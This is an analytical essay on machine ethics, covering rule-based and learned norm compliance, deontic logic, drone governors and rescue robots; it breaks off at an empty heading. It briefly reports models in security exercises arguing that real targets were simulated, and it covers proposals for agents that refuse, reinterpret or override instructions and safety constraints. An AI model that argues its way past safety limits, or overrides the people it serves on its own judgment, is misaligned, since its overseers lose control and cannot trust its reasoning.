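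Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend artificial moral agents but accept that a toaster only needs to be safe. They think a machine needs more than safety in three kinds of case: when inaction would allow harm, as when someone falls into a river; when it must weigh one person's safety against another's; and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, they would require moral judgment from the machine only if passing the decision to a human was impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their position is much easier to defend than that of Scheutz (2017), who in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* urges moral competence for every cognitive system meant for human social settings.

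### Narrowing the setting

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always handled dangerous machines with guards and restrictions, such as covering lawnmower blades and keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that even a very complex machine is harmless in a closed setting. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may make a move its designers did not expect, but it can only affect the game.

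Rosas agrees about AlphaGo and concludes that the danger comes from a system's breadth, not its unpredictability. He imagines a future robot that can learn about any subject and move around freely. Such a robot would learn how people get hurt, and he thinks it would be unwise to give it that knowledge without also teaching it that harm is bad.

Rosas doubted that people could cut knowledgeable machines off from action. Language models now give broad knowledge even to agents that are allowed to do very little. The model behind a shop's refund agent, for example, may contain a great deal of information about medicine, law and bereavement. People can largely restrict the agent's payments, but the messages it writes freely are much harder to restrict.

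According to *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, engineers have traditionally kept machines safe by either confining them to controlled places, as with factory arms, or giving them very limited abilities, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither approach works well for a care robot, which has to share a room with a patient and be strong enough to lift them.

Robbins later developed the idea of restricted settings under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone the way a humanoid robot at a sink might. Driverless cars would similarly need separate zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and with signs the cars could read in any weather. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave people everywhere else with human drivers, who are more dangerous than driverless cars. A car could also break down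 inside the zone, or an animal could get in.

Waymo's low crash rate on ordinary streets supports their point about cost. But it also suggests that cars can do well outside a sealed zone without explicit ethics, because the fixes Waymo has described for its failures contain no ethical terms.

### Handing the decision to a person

Some decisions must be made faster than a human can make them. Ben Byford gives driverless cars and stock-trading algorithms as examples, and adds that a car's passengers may not stay alert enough to take over. Formosa and Ryan argue that a car in an unavoidable crash must therefore make its own moral choice about whom to hit.

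A crash happens too fast for a human to decide how the car should respond, but people can make that decision years earlier, for example by setting a rule that the car may not endanger anyone who isn't already in danger. Rosas expects that artificial moral agents will eventually become inevitable, but still thinks cars facing these dilemmas should probably be implicit ethical agents that comply with the law.

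Scheutz describes a slower and more difficult case, in which a robot cares for a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and would have no side effects, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the connection is down. It can break the rule or let the patient suffer for no reason. Scheutz suggests that a human carer might consider how bad the pain was, feel empathy, and be ready to justify breaking the rule afterwards.

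A doctor could also settle this case in advance with a standing instruction. It might allow the robot to give one dose of a named painkiller if the supervisor had not answered for ten minutes, the patient had taken none for six hours and certain warning signs were absent. The robot could follow this instruction without having a concept of mercy.

Scheutz could fairly reply that the next case will be different. The patient might ask for someone else's tablets, or beg the robot not to tell her daughter how ill she is. A designer can write a rule for any situation once somebody has described it, so no single example can prove that rules will fail to cover some cases. But being able to write the rule afterwards does not show that designers would have thought of the situation in time.

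There may also be no person for the machine to ask. Adam Poulsen points to the worldwide shortage of carers, as do the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson. Fossa considers programming machines to freeze when a situation calls for moral evaluation, but he thinks this would make them less appealing, and that expecting people to decide what to automate on purely moral grounds is naive. He may be right, but he is predicting what people will do. A company that deploys more robots than its staff can support has itself created part of the need for machine ethics.

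Even some supporters of machine ethics would leave difficult decisions to people. The Andersons would not let machines act autonomously in areas without consensus about the right behaviour. Similarly, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, would have trained professionals handle tasks that are too ethically complex for robots.

### Whether anything less than moral reasoning would work

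Scheutz tries to show that simpler methods fail by improving a robot's decision rule step by step. The robot starts with a rule to do A in situation S. If A is sometimes wrong, engineers can add a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the engineers have it choose the best action that isn't forbidden. But sometimes every available action, including waiting, is forbidden. The robot could then fall back on whichever action scores highest, but that score may measure time and battery use rather than harm.

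The next step is to include harm in the score, and Scheutz thinks that combining it with ordinary costs causes further trouble. Suppose a robot finds a badly wounded person and picks the action with the lowest value of

cost = w × P(death) + energy used

where w is the weight on a death. Carrying the person to hospital uses 30 units of energy and leaves a 5% chance of death. Calling for help and waiting uses one unit but leaves a 15% chance. If w is 200, carrying costs 10 + 30 = 40 and waiting costs 30 + 1 = 31, so the robot waits in order to save its battery. If w is 1,000, carrying costs 80 and waiting costs 151, so it carries the person. A higher weight solves this case, but Scheutz suspects that the right balance between moral and ordinary costs changes with the situation.

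In the end, Scheutz rejects scores for moral dilemmas because the robot will not have the right numbers in time and people disagree about the answer. He wants robots to weigh obligations, norms and values as humans do. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes a less ambitious alternative, a broad set of values with rules for prioritising them. This would not require the machine to be a genuine moral agent, but it would still represent ethics explicitly if the machine used those values to choose its actions.

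Scheutz's argument that simple methods fail does not show that moral reasoning would succeed, and he concedes that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of. If people disagree about a dilemma, a robot that reasoned as they do would still arrive at one of the disputed answers, though it might be able to explain why.

Scheutz also sets aside how the robot would perceive that a situation is morally charged. That is a large omission, because many of the worst failures on the road and in software began when a machine did not recognise what was in front of it. In a related objection, the philosopher Joris Graff argued in 2024 that acting well depends on moral sensitivity, a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. In Graff's view, fixed rules are too rigid for this, and systems that learn from examples may generalise badly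 because they do not share the human way of life that gives those examples their meaning.

The best support for explicit ethics probably comes from ordinary conversation rather than dilemmas. The refund agent's misleading offer of store credit and its message to the widower passed every check on money, data and recipients. A model that could recognize deception and manipulation in general might avoid both messages, along with many others that no designer would think to list. The shop would then have less need to restrict the agent to prewritten replies.

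Moral reasoning might do more harm than good overall, even if it helps in some situations. Suppose a company runs 10,000 care robots that each make 100 decisions a day, or 365 million decisions a year across the fleet. Once a year, each robot meets a situation that no rule covers and no human can resolve in time. If moral reasoning turned a bad choice into a good one every time this happened, it would prevent 10,000 bad choices a year. But if it also wrongly overrode a sound rule in one of every 10,000 decisions, it would cause about 36,500. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters in which situations a machine is allowed to use moral reasoning.

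### Ethics beyond safety

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machine ethicists who aim to prevent harm should call their machines safe rather than moral. Those who aim for something more should explain what it is, since ethics also concerns rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey likewise wants researchers to pursue "safe" machines instead of misusing the word "ethical". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, calling attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided and proposing a science of safety engineering that would prove intelligent systems safe.

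Fossa answers with the case of a patient who is severely weakened but still of sound mind and decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without injuring her would be physically safe but would arguably be acting wrongly. The case is a good example of a moral problem that is not a safety problem. It doesn't show that the robot needs moral reasoning, because a rule to stop feeding any competent patient who refuses food would also work.

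Supporters of machine ethics disagree about what should happen when ethics and safety conflict. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, to respect their independence, but takes them back if the user is about to hit something. In this design, safety always comes first, and the machine makes ethical decisions only within limits that people have set. By contrast, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a delivery robot on a bridge that detects someone drowning. It argues that a rescue may be morally required even if the robot risks pushing another person off the bridge on the way, so a higher moral reason should sometimes override a safety constraint.

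A well-informed human rescuer might well take that risk. But a machine that is allowed to break a safety constraint for a good reason may also break it for a reason that only seems good. In Anthropic's security exercises, models repeatedly produced arguments that real targets were simulated. Until machines can judge such reasons much more reliably, Poulsen's ordering is the better default, although it will occasionally prevent a rescue.

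### Risks of giving machines ethics

Explicit ethics could also create new dangers. Stephen Cave and colleagues argued in 2019 that moral machines could fail or be turned into immoral ones, marginalise other value systems, come to deserve moral consideration, and weaken people's moral agency. Alan Winfield and a colleague provided some evidence for the danger of corruption when they made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code. Winfield studies explicitly ethical robots as a scientist but doubts that people should use them in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want the public consulted before they were used, and stricter regulation than for other robots.

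Even mild cases show the danger of imposing one set of values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that merely extends its owner's reach should fetch the glass, while one that looks after the owner's health should probably refuse, unless perhaps the owner is dying and wants comfort. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions. Formosa and Ryan think that a human relative should usually fetch the drink, out of respect for the elderly person's choices.

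*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) argues that agents should be able to refuse, reinterpret or safely modify instructions that conflict with safety constraints, moral norms or the user's underlying intent. In the wine example, protecting the woman's health conflicts with respecting her right to choose. Agreeing on a setting with her beforehand would respect her choice better than leaving the robot to decide whether to rebel.

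Formosa and Ryan reply that several of these worries are reasons for care rather than for abandoning the project. They point out that people already make moral decisions despite disagreement, and that regulators can assign legal responsibility to owners or manufacturers. This is a fair answer to calls for a complete ban, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a simpler safeguard would do the same job.

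### Facts about deployment and the meaning of "moral"

Some of these disputes persist because people mean different things by "moral agent". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a demanding sense, in which artificial moral agents have rights and responsibilities, from a weaker one borrowed from software engineering. Fossa thinks van Wynsberghe and Robbins mostly object to agents in the demanding sense, whereas he wants tools that work within morally relevant constraints. His criticism is only partly fair, because they define an artificial moral agent as one that reasons morally without real-time human input, which doesn't require consciousness or responsibility. However, some of their objections, such as the worry that users will think a robot cares about them, do depend on the richer associations of "moral agent".

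Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness, and they classify it as a simple explicit ethical agent. But if the program only compares two counts in one kind of emergency, it contains no concept of happiness and is better classed as an implicit ethical agent. Crash tests could not show which classification is right, because both describe the same car.

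The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) draws on a philosophical tradition in which ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy. In that sense a truly autonomous machine is ethical by definition, but the definition doesn't establish what a robotaxi needs to work without a driver. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) separates autonomy as a capability from moral autonomy, and makes the more substantial claim that systems without moral autonomy are riskier because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own. That claim depends on whether machines that reason freely about morality tend to reach conclusions people would accept, which is far from certain.

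Hutler and colleagues offer another argument, which does not depend on foresight. Under their "Partnership Principle", people may not use a robot to escape their own duties. A nurse who must not harm patients, for example, may delegate a task to a robot only if she reasonably believes that it will not violate that duty. This is a good reason to require acceptable behaviour, but a robot could meet that requirement through physical limits alone.

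| Disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| How often machines face moral choices that no precaution covers | Records of incidents and near misses |
| Whether a human can decide in time | Response times and staffing levels, including in emergencies |
| Whether moral reasoning improves those choices | Comparing the same machine with and without it |
| Whether an automated Corti or a lane-counting car is a moral agent | An agreed definition |
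| Whether to accept a less useful machine in order to keep people in charge | A moral judgment, informed by the facts above |

Better records would narrow the factual disputes, but they would not settle what should be allowed. A town's residents could know exactly how many of them would go without help if unsupervised care robots were banned, and still disagree about whether to ban them.

Winfield wrote in 2019 that explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes, and that a moratorium on selling them was therefore premature. Companies now sell language models that they have trained on written principles. People can test whether this training makes the models behave better even if they disagree about whether the models are explicit ethical agents.

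## Can obligations and permissions be written as ordinary safety constraints?

Much of what people want from a well-behaved machine takes the form of rules about what it must, may and must not do. Engineers already have a precise language for safety rules. If designers can translate obligations and permissions into that language in advance, a machine can follow them without any concept of "ought".

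Safety constraints are usually written in linear temporal logic, which describes a run, or whole course of events. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment of the run, and "eventually p" means that it holds at some moment. A rule for train doors might be "always: if the train is moving, the doors are closed". Engineers can use formulas like this to compute shields, which stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions.

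Deontic logic deals instead with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In an interview by Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin values it because a system that uses it can explain its reasoning to people, though he says it "may or may not matter" to machine ethics.

Temporal and deontic logic have a similar structure: something is eventually true if its negation is not always true, and something is permitted if its negation is not obligatory. This similarity does not by itself justify translating "obligatory" as "always" and "permitted" as "eventually".

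### A car and a solid line

Suppose a driverless car has three rules:

1. It must not cross a solid line.
2. If it has crossed one anyway, it must return to its lane at the first safe gap.
3. It may cross when a police officer directs it to.

The obvious translation of the first rule is "always: the car does not cross". If the car crosses once, perhaps to avoid a falling ladder, this formula is false for the whole run. It stays false whether the car returns promptly or drives ten miles against the traffic, so it gives the car no further guidance. Restarting the formula after the crossing would not help, because a car that stayed on the wrong side would never cross again and so would comply.

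The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when somebody has broken another obligation. A designer could write it as "always: if the car is on the wrong side and there is a safe gap, it returns". Requiring both formulas is equivalent to requiring the first alone, because any run with a crossing already violates the first, and a run without one satisfies the second automatically. If the designer keeps only the second formula, the car may cross at any time, provided it comes back at the next safe gap.

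The third rule is a permission, so the car cannot break it. When the officer allows the car to cross, it complies whether it crosses or waits. Translating the rule as "eventually the car crosses" would wrongly require it to cross. The permission can instead be written as an exception to the first rule, which becomes "always: if no officer is directing the car across, it does not cross".

The exception also affects the second rule, because the duty to return has to depend on whether the crossing was a violation. If an officer directs the car over the line to get round a crash, it should not swerve back into the closed lane at the first gap. A designer can add a state called "unlawfully across" to the software, which begins when the car crosses without an officer's direction and ends when it returns.

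### Governatori's privacy example

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) argues that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real legal norms. Its example is an imaginary privacy law that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the information before looking at it. The law also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

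Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the violation of collecting it. But the company was never permitted to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, agreed with this reading.

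Governatori's translation gives the opposite answer. It turns "permitted to collect" into "eventually collects", so the medical rule becomes "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so the formula in effect treats that illegal collection as permission and no longer forbids collecting medical information.

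Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that "eventually" is a bad translation of "permitted". Their formula describes the illegal runs directly. A run is illegal if, at some moment without a court order, the company collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys. Two similar formulas identify the fully compliant runs and the runs whose only violations are excused.

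Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that people would first have to work out which norms apply and when, so the formulas would only record their conclusions. That is a good objection to temporal logic as a theory of legal reasoning, but it matters less for a car, whose designers can do that reasoning in advance.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that each side was partly right. Temporal formulas can describe which runs comply with an obligation, as Alechina and colleagues had done, but the paper proves that no temporal formula can behave exactly as "obligatory" does. If one could, it would have to be true of any run that complies with the obligation. But its negation, "this is not obligatory", is a permission, which no run can break, so the negation would have to be true of the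 same run, which is a contradiction.

Deontic logic has its own difficulties. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbour, and who ought to say he is coming if he goes. If he does not go, he ought not to say he is coming, and in fact he does not go. These statements seem consistent, but *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains that standard deontic logic cannot represent them adequately. The most direct translation implies that the man both ought and ought not to say he is coming. Logicians have proposed many repairs, including one in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) that treats norms as constraints that can be pre-empted.

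### Checking the norms before every move

A machine can also reason with deontic logic while it runs. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), tested this on Pac-Man, an arcade game whose character eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. They gave a trained agent a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

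1. It turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
2. It applies rules about what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost might be in the next cell north.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The agent picks the best remaining move. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the lesser evil, scoring each move by the norms it follows minus the norms it breaks.

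The prover uses a defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The researchers ran 100 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
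| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid risky places | 87% | 1,336 | 0 | 0.88 |

The researchers added the rule about risky places after seeing in the supervisor's records where Pac-Man could be unable to comply. The drop from one blue ghost in 100 games to none could easily be chance. They also changed the agent's behaviour by editing the rules, without retraining it, which is the more useful result.

The supervisor must run a theorem prover before every move, which takes time. It also checks only the next move, so the agent can reach a position where every option breaks a norm.

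### Translating the norms in advance

In their 2022 study, Neufeld and colleagues tried running the prover only once, before training. Their algorithm goes through every combination of relevant facts, uses the prover to find which ones violate a norm after any exceptions are applied, and produces temporal formulas that rule those out. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so 20 facts give about a million and 40 give about a trillion.

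The researchers tried the method on a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. One set of norms forbade deforestation but let the merchant take wood if it was carrying none. The best route under the formulas matched the supervisor's, and the merchant took one piece of wood. The researchers chose the routes under the formulas by hand because the shielding software they needed was still in development.

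Because the formulas describe states rather than actions, they can forbid too much. For example, they express "do not fell a tree" as a ban on going from a place with a tree to a place with wood. That could also stop the merchant from walking to a neighbouring place where wood was already lying.

Contrary-to-duty obligations caused more serious trouble. A "pacifist" merchant had to avoid areas where bandits attack but, if it entered one, had to hand over its goods instead of fighting. The only way out of its home area led through a dangerous one, so under formulas that required full compliance, it could never leave. When the researchers dropped the duty to avoid danger, its best route also went through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. With the supervisor, the merchant behaved as they wanted, giving up its goods where it had to and otherwise staying out of danger.

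### A separate penalty for each violation

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) solved the pacifist problem without a theorem prover. For each norm, they wrote a temporal formula describing a violation and set a penalty for it. A small state machine tracks each formula, and the agent learns to maximize its reward minus the penalties.

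The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. It learned to go through the dangerous area it couldn't avoid, hand over its goods there, and avoid the second area. The state machine resets after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area after entering the first, which is the same problem as with the solid line. The researchers represent a permission as a bonus that cancels a penalty.

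The same method would work for the car. Suppose the car loses 100 points for crossing the line, unless an officer directs it to cross, and 20 points for each safe gap it passes up while it is unlawfully across.

| What the car does | "Always: the car does not cross" | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | True | 0 |
| Crosses, then returns at the first safe gap | False | 100 |
| Crosses, then passes up three safe gaps before returning | False | 160 |
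| Crosses when an officer directs it to | False | 0 |

Rewarding compliance instead can backfire. In one worked example, a merchant earns a reward for every step in which it breaks no rule, so it may do best by staying among the bandits and repeatedly failing to escape. The reward had to be below about 60 points to prevent this, but above 103 to make the merchant obey the rule.

Somebody still has to choose the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates them from a ranking of the norms. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) reports a proof that if the norms do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations over time. But the calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small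 game.

A strict ranking of norms can also produce absurd results. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that a car whose top priority is avoiding collisions would never leave the garage, since every trip carries some risk. They instead let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight worsening on a higher-ranked one, and find suitable penalties by training many agents and comparing them.

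They returned to Pac-Man with neural-network agents. With the better of two learning methods, the vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten from 3.6 per game to 0.005. In a harder test, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, was forbidden to eat ghosts, and had to give up a turn after eating one. The duty to eat a ghost took priority, so the ideal was to eat exactly one. The better method met that duty in about 97% of games, ate 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always gave up the turn.

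The results depended heavily on the learning method. When the researchers left out the rule about giving up a turn, the other method failed the first duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. Agents that learned from screen images could not handle the conflict at all. The method also assumes that the software already has the relevant facts, so a car would have to recognise the solid line and the officer.

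### Whether the running machine needs "ought"

The trained agents could handle prohibitions, exceptions and duties that arise from violations without a separate category of obligation. They used a learned policy and some state machines that tracked events. Designers can therefore express a known set of norms without the concept of "ought", provided they allow for violations instead of treating every norm as unbreakable. But an agent may break a rule if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. Designers could keep hard constraints for the most dangerous actions and use penalties for rules such as the one about solid lines.

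Having the machine reason explicitly about obligations as it runs would not make it ethical, either. Neufeld and colleagues wrote in 2021 that ethical and legal norms differ only in how they arise, not in what follows from them. Their prover would handle a traffic rule the same way as a rule against cruelty.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue, as Scheutz does, that explicit ethics seems necessary because designers cannot foresee every situation. A deontic reasoner helps with part of this problem because it can combine rules in situations that nobody has checked, but somebody still has to write the rules.

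The best practical reason to represent obligations and permissions explicitly is that norms change. Suppose a country starts to let cars cross solid lines to pass cyclists. If the car uses a supervisor, an engineer adds one permission and it takes effect immediately. If the norms have been translated into formulas, engineers have to rerun the translation and compute a new shield. If the norms are enforced through penalties, engineers may have to retrain the car's software. In the 2026 study, searching for penalties meant training 500 agents for each set of norms. The longest runs took about five hours per agent, or some 2,500 hours for all 500 on a single processor core.

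A car company could easily do that when traffic law changes every few years, and it would have to retest the car anyway. It would be much less practical for a home robot whose owner changes the house rules every week.

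## What happened when robots were given explicit ethical rules?

Researchers have built a few controllers that choose a robot's or vehicle's actions by applying ethical rules. Most of these experiments do not support the case for explicit ethics, because an ordinary safety function with no ethical terms could have produced the same behaviour.

### A governor for armed drones

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed drones, which checks each proposed attack before any weapon fires. It stores the laws of war and the rules for a particular mission as logical formulas. An attack may go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one rule requires it. One prohibition applies when

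target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark

The group demonstrated the governor in a flight simulator. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched for a weapon and a release point that would spare both buildings, then approved a strike that might kill the people in the taxi.

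A no-fire zone on the drone's map would have protected the cemetery, but it would not have been enough for the convoy. There the governor had to compare the expected damage with the target's military importance, using a table of how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of importance. Engineers who plan rocket launches also compare expected casualties with a limit that people have set, so ordinary safety software could apply such a table once people had made the moral judgment of what values to put in it.

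Arkin's group used made-up values for the table and the weapons, and assumed that the drone could tell soldiers from civilians. *Machine Ethics* notes that the governor never ran on a real robot. Nallur (2020) argues in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate.

### A robot that gets in the way

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that risks a collision to keep someone out of danger. They imagined a person about to walk into a hole and a nearby robot with four possible actions. They scored the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and gave a slow collision a 4.

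| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still, and she would fall in.

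The researchers tested the idea with e-pucks, which are hand-sized wheeled robots, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. The hole was virtual, and another e-puck played the person. Twice a second, software simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. The e-puck playing the person could not detect the hole, but it turned away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way.

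The ethical robot always avoided the hole itself, and it rescued a single "person" in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not report how many runs there were. They then added a second "person", heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 or so runs. It could hesitate between the two until it was too late to reach either, which Winfield (2014) called "dithering" in a blog post.

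Even the successes depended on chance. Small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one "person" appear to be in danger first, and the robot went to that one. A tie-breaking rule would have prevented the hesitation, but the researchers left it out because they thought the choice should be made on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. That concern seems misplaced when the alternative is to save nobody, since an ethicist with no reason to prefer either stranger could recommend tossing a coin.

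An ordinary safety function could also have produced the rescues. The rule "if anyone is heading for the hole, move into their path" contains no ethical term, and the robot's software worked in much the same way. It added a pull towards anyone in danger to the usual pull towards the robot's destination.

Critics call such machines "safety plus" for this reason. *Machine Ethics* replies with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The act keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it a moral act. The paper argues that robots have no intentions but their designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies those good intentions. This argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a lift door that reopens for a trapped hand, whose designers had good intentions too.

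### Proving that an agent picks the "least unethical" plan

Some researchers have tried to prove that a machine will follow its ethical rules. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype program that gives an unmanned aircraft a ranked list of outcomes to avoid. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, and a planner offers three routes.

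| Route | What it risks | Rank of each risk (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging the aircraft; hitting runway lights | 1; 2 |
| Turn right | Damaging the aircraft; hitting a member of staff | 1; 3 |
| Continue straight on | Hitting an aircraft with people on board | 4 |

The program compares the worst risk of each route, so it turns left. If the worst risks tie, it compares the remaining risks. For example, when the aircraft runs low on fuel, it can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both options risk damaging critical infrastructure, but the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the program picks the road.

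The researchers then used model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a program can reach. They checked a scenario in which another aircraft keeps approaching head-on. They proved that whenever the program chose a plan that risked breaking a rule, every other plan it had not yet tried risked breaking a rule at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

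The proof covers the choice between plans but not the information it is based on. The researchers wrote the planner's answers for each scenario in advance, including the list of risks. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore say in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The ranking also ignores probability. If the planner listed a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person as a risk, the program would choose a plan that was certain to wreck the aircraft in order to avoid it.

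An ordinary priority list would produce the same choices. Waymo addressed its school bus violations with a similar short list, which put staying still ahead of clearing the way. The aircraft's designers started from general principles such as not harming people, but they had already turned these into physical outcomes for each phase of flight.

A machine can also behave as such a proof guarantees and still let people come to harm. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the e-puck experiment as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the ethical software never selects an action that it predicts will let a person fall in, unless every other action has the same result. Yet about 72% of the time, one of the two people fell in.

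The robot's first move caused the problem. Nobody was in danger yet, so it went to the safe square nearest its destination, which left the hole between it and one of the people. The software predicts the results of only one action at a time, so it could not detect that this move would make a later rescue impossible. The supervisor for the Pac-Man agent had the same weakness. A rule to stay on the people's side of the hole would probably have saved more people than a better ethical ranking.

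Later designs separate the ethical software from the rest of the robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put it in its own layer above an ordinary controller, partly so that engineers can verify it. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws, the third of which requires a robot to protect itself. They report a proof that the governor selects a task that breaks the third law only when every other task breaks the first or second.

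Dennis and Fisher also warn that such proofs do not show that the rules are right, and they give an example from their own work. They had programmed a smart home's software to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. If a fire broke out after dark, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone.

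The designers had valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad consequence was the means to a good one, and the software ruled out the evacuation. The researchers could not agree on a fix at the time, although they now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate side effect of the lights.

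A fire alarm wired to the light switch would have done better. Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing ethical software against specific requirements. Their example, that the home always evacuates people in a fire, is an ordinary safety constraint.

### Duties learned from cases

Susan and Michael Anderson had a program learn an ethical principle from examples instead of writing it themselves. Their *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good* describes how they applied the principle to Nao, a small humanoid robot, so that it could remind patients to take their medicine. The robot has three duties: to help the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's right to decide.

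The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had already judged which decision was right. Using inductive logic, the program derived the general principle that a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The learning took place during design, and the Andersons then wrote the principle into the robot's software.

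Before the robot starts work, a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how quickly each would happen. The robot uses these figures to calculate how well it is meeting each duty as time passes. It applies the principle to decide when to remind the patient, and emails the doctor only if the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

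For any one medicine, a timer could do the same job, perhaps by reminding the patient after an hour and emailing the doctor after four. The principle is more useful with many medicines, because it can produce a suitable delay for each from the doctor's figures. It is also more like explicit ethics than the e-puck's rule is, since giving less weight to the patient's right to decide would change the delay for every medicine. But an engineer could write a formula for the delays without mentioning duties, and the robot makes only one kind of decision.

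The Andersons demonstrated the medicine robot but report no trial that counted its successes. They did ask five ethicists to assess the judgments of a related system, GenEth. According to *Machine Ethics*, agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. Agreement was lowest on whether to accept a patient's treatment decision as final, which is close to the question the medicine robot has to answer.

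### Sharing out the risk of a crash

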